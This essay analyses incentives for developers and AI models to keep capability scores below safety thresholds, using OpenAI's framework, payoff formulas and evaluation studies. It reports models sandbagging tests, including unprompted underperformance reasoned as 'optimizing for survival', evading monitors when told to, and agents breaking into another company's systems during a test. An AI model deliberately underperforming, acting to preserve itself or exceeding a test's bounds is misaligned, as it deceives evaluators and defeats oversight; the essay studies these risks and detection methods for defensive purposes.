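OpenAI's framework requires no special safeguards for a model below the High capability threshold. At High, OpenAI must tighten security during development and, in biology and cybersecurity, have safeguards against misuse in place before release. At Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient. In May 2026, when OpenAI published a separate document on legal requirements, it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

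Both the developer, which chooses and runs the tests, and the model that takes them might prefer a score below the threshold.

### What the developer gains below the line

Suppose a model really has a dangerous capability. Releasing it is worth *R* to the developer, and the safeguards cost *K*, including any delay. Let *H* be the loss that the developer itself can expect from misuse or accidents without the safeguards, and *h* the smaller loss with them. The developer's payoffs are then

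below the line: *R* − *H*

above the line: *R* − *K* − *h*

The developer does better by staying below the threshold if the cost of the safeguards, *K*, is greater than the reduction in its own expected losses, *H* − *h*. For example, the safeguards might cost $100 million and reduce those losses by $60 million. If they also prevented $400 million of expected harm to other people, they would be well worth having, but the developer would still gain $40 million by staying below the threshold.

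The burden of reaching a capability threshold depends on the level. The coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors send suspicious requests to a weaker model, but the company expected this to affect very little traffic.

Responding to the possibility of reaching Critical took much more time and computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a two-week pause in some of its training and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. The company estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. Some of this burden came from a separate incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a cybersecurity test.

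A high level can also have commercial benefits. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales of its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. An official finding that a model is exceptionally good at this work might attract customers, although the company has to limit access to its most advanced abilities.

### Who has to prove what

A developer can influence the result through how hard it tests. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. If it does, weak tests find it 30 per cent of the time and thorough tests 90 per cent. Neither kind ever finds a capability that isn't there. Counting only the cost of the safeguards, again $100 million, the developer can expect to pay:

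| Rule | With weak tests | With thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model is above the line only if tests demonstrate the capability | $6 million | $18 million |
| The model is above the line unless thorough tests find nothing | $100 million | $18 million |

Under the first rule, the developer saves $12 million by testing weakly, and weak tests are probably cheaper to run. Under the second, it saves $82 million by testing thoroughly. But it would save more with tests that looked thorough and still missed the capability, so someone other than the developer may need to judge whether the tests are good enough.

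OpenAI's framework has elements of both rules. It treats any single set of results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to make it do more. But if automated test results stay below their warning levels, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is below the capability threshold and recommend no further action. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

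A model can also score badly because it refuses to answer. On one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30 per cent of the time, which made it look less capable than it was. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, OpenAI counts such responses as successes when deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

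### Placing a model above the line when in doubt

OpenAI applied its safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out. The model was the first to pass all three of the company's warning tests, which covered hacking puzzles, attacks on web applications and longer attacks on simulated networks. It solved 12 of the 15 network scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI regarded passing all three tests as necessary for High but not sufficient.

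Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less cautious and said that the model "hits" High, according to Fortune (2026). But *Model Evaluation*, by the outside security company Irregular, describes the High label as conservative and reports that the model completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. OpenAI therefore seems to have acted on a real doubt, but the precaution was easy to take because OpenAI could still release the model straight away.

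The decision about GPT-6 Astra was more disruptive. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that this unreleased model had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this could delay the release.

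OpenAI placed Astra at Critical on 1 September, after further tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer. For the 25 days between the two announcements, OpenAI accepted some of the burdens of a Critical rating without being sure that the model had reached that level.

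During that time, OpenAI let work on Astra continue if it met the new controls. This may be consistent with the framework's rule about halting development, but OpenAI wrote the controls, decided whether they were sufficient and chose when each project could restart.

These two decisions are evidence against the prediction that a developer will always keep its models below the threshold if it can. They don't show how often developers resolve doubts the other way, because a company that tests weakly and finds nothing has no decision to announce. The Astra decision also came less than a month after the Hugging Face incident, when another failure would probably have been unusually damaging for OpenAI. This would raise *H* in the formula and make the safeguards more attractive.

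### When a low score would pay the model

Deliberate underperformance by an AI model on a test is called *sandbagging*. It isn't obvious why a model would gain from it, since most safeguards restrict the people who use the model. But training or instructions may have given the model a goal that the restrictions would make harder to achieve. Underperforming is then the model's best response if

*d* × *G* > *q* × *L*

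Here *d* is how much underperforming reduces the chance of crossing the threshold, and *G* is how much staying below it advances the model's goal. The chance that testers find out is *q*, and *L* is the resulting loss, for example if they retrain the model. Suppose that underperforming cuts the chance of crossing the threshold from 80 to 20 per cent, *G* is 10 and *L* is 50. Underperforming then benefits the model if the chance of being found out is below 12 per cent. The incentive resembles the ratchet effect, with safeguards in place of a cut in the piece rate.

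The model would also have to recognise the test, because if it did badly at everything, it would be of little use and its developer would probably change its training. Evaluators therefore check a model's written reasoning for *evaluation awareness*, meaning signs that it has identified a situation as a test.

### Instructed, trained and unprompted sandbagging

The clearest demonstrations involve models that researchers told to underperform, or "sandbag". According to *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026), van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models could sandbag on some tests and not on others. In the same year, Tice and colleagues recovered hidden abilities by adding random noise to sandbagging models.

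More recent models can be harder to catch sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to sandbag, could do so without alerting monitors designed to detect it. This suggests that *q* may be low for such a model, but it doesn't show that Astra would underperform without the instruction.

Researchers can also train a model to hide an ability or a goal, which gives them a known case for testing detection methods. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) first looked for models that would hide a goal on their own when they suspected oversight. None of 13 open models did so reliably, so the researchers used two models instructed to hide a goal and one that another group had trained to seek reward. A method that works on models like these might still fail on a model that developed the behaviour on its own.

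Evidence of unprompted sandbagging is scarcer. In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined GPT-5 before its release. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities useful for a long-term goal. Goals the testers wrote into its instructions strongly affected how deceptive it was, so this kind of test doesn't show what a model would do without such a goal.

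GPT-5.3-Codex is closer to the case in the formula. Apollo found that it occasionally sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it an explicit goal. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. Sandbagging on these questions would have made little difference to its official level, because OpenAI was already treating the model as High in biology as a precaution.

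Apollo's later tests of Astra were less informative. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in about half of the samples. At the next-highest setting, it did so in 41 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for GPT-5.5. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's good conduct.

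Astra's score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, is more useful evidence, because a model holding back to avoid the Critical level would be unlikely to score so high. A high score demonstrates an ability, so sandbagging can only cast doubt on a finding that a model is below a threshold. The perfect score is little evidence of whether Astra held back on tests in other fields.

### Scoring worse than a guesser

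Psychologists can detect some people who fake memory loss or other mental impairments by asking them multiple-choice questions. Somebody who knows nothing can still get some right by guessing, so a person who does much worse than guessing would produce must know enough to avoid the right answers.

On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.3. The chance of getting 15 or fewer right is

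sum over *i* from 0 to 15 of C(100, *i*) × 0.25^*i* × 0.75^(100 − *i*) ≈ 0.011

where C(100, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* answers are right. A score of 20 or less is unremarkable, since guessing produces one about 15 per cent of the time. A score of 15 or less has only about a 1 per cent chance. An evaluator who tests many models needs a stricter limit, because about one in every hundred honest guessers will score that low.

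Cacioli tried this below-chance test on three small open models, which answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so guessing would score about 10 per cent. Cacioli told the models to underperform deliberately and to act like a much weaker model. A score of about 6 per cent or lower would have been clear evidence that a model was avoiding the right answers. The lowest of the 12 scores was 15.6 per cent.

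Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly did not follow the instruction to do badly. Llama-3-8B did, and its score in economics fell from 49 to 30 per cent. It did this largely by choosing options E and F much more often, whatever the question, so its score rose by 33 percentage points on physics questions where E was the right answer.

Cacioli also told the models to pick the answer they thought least likely to be right. Qwen and Phi then scored below 10 per cent in seven of their eight results, the lowest being 2.4 per cent. They could avoid right answers, but a general instruction to underperform didn't lead them to do so.

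A sudden preference for particular letters may therefore be a better warning sign in small models. This needs further testing. Cacioli didn't shuffle the order of the options, so the pattern could partly reflect how the questions were written. Larger models might also respond differently, and the trial covered only models that were following an instruction.

A more basic problem with the below-chance test is that a sandbagging model only has to score below the policy's line, which can be well above chance. Suppose the line is 60 out of 100 on a four-option test, and a model could score 80. It could stay under the line by scoring 59, far above the 25 expected from guessing. The below-chance test can expose a model that avoids nearly every right answer, but passing it doesn't show that a model performed as well as it could. Cacioli notes that scores below chance are rare even among people who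 fake an impairment.

### Safety margins and combined tests

A developer can set its warning line below the level that it considers dangerous. If a score of 80 indicates danger and the tests may underestimate a model by 15 points, a warning line at 65 allows for the error. Some harmless models will then get safeguards they don't need, so a wide margin is easier to accept when those safeguards impose little burden, as was the case for GPT-5.3-Codex.

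A margin helps with noisy or incomplete testing, but it only lowers the threshold, and a model that can control its score could stay below that one too. When sandbagging is a concern, the OpenAI framework calls for either a testing method that overcomes it or a conservative upper estimate of what the model could have scored.

Using several tests makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but how the developer combines them matters. Suppose a dangerous model has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of three tests and a harmless one has a 10 per cent chance, and that the results are independent:

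| Rule for placing a model above the line | Dangerous model above the line | Harmless model above the line |
|---|---|---|
| It passes all three tests | 73% | 0.1% |
| It passes at least one test | 99.9% | 27% |

A sandbagging model can stay below the line by failing just one test if the rule requires it to pass all three, but it has to fail all three if passing any one is enough to cross. OpenAI's February decision depended on a model passing all three tests, although the Safety Advisory Group also considers other evidence. Considering other evidence makes the decision harder for a model to game than a fixed score, but it gives the developer more room to reach the answer it prefers.

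### Evaluators, rivals and a smaller cliff

Outside evaluators have less reason than the developer to want a low score. New York's exams became more reliable when teachers stopped marking their own pupils' papers, but outside AI evaluators still depend on the developer for access. OpenAI's framework leaves it to OpenAI to decide when a model needs outside testing. Apollo had high-volume access to Astra's reasoning for only two of its three days. A model could also sandbag an outside evaluator's tests, just as it could its developer's.

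A developer that pauses when its model crosses a capability threshold may fall behind a rival that doesn't. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if it can confirm that a competitor has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and still protect the public better than that competitor does.

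OpenAI has since proposed capability limits that would apply to all developers, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models crossed a limit. If every company had to meet the same standard, taking precautions wouldn't put any of them at a disadvantage.

The proposal would base the limits mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The company also left open how anyone would enforce the limits. Without a measure that others can verify, each developer would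 have a reason to report a result on the favourable side of the limit.

Developers can also reduce the jump in requirements at a formal capability threshold by applying safeguards before a model reaches it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each stage, from training through employee use to public release. The company now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including whenever employees use them with tools. It says its new requirements slow releases, and it has held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer or model gains less from a low score on a capability test when many of the safeguards apply anyway.
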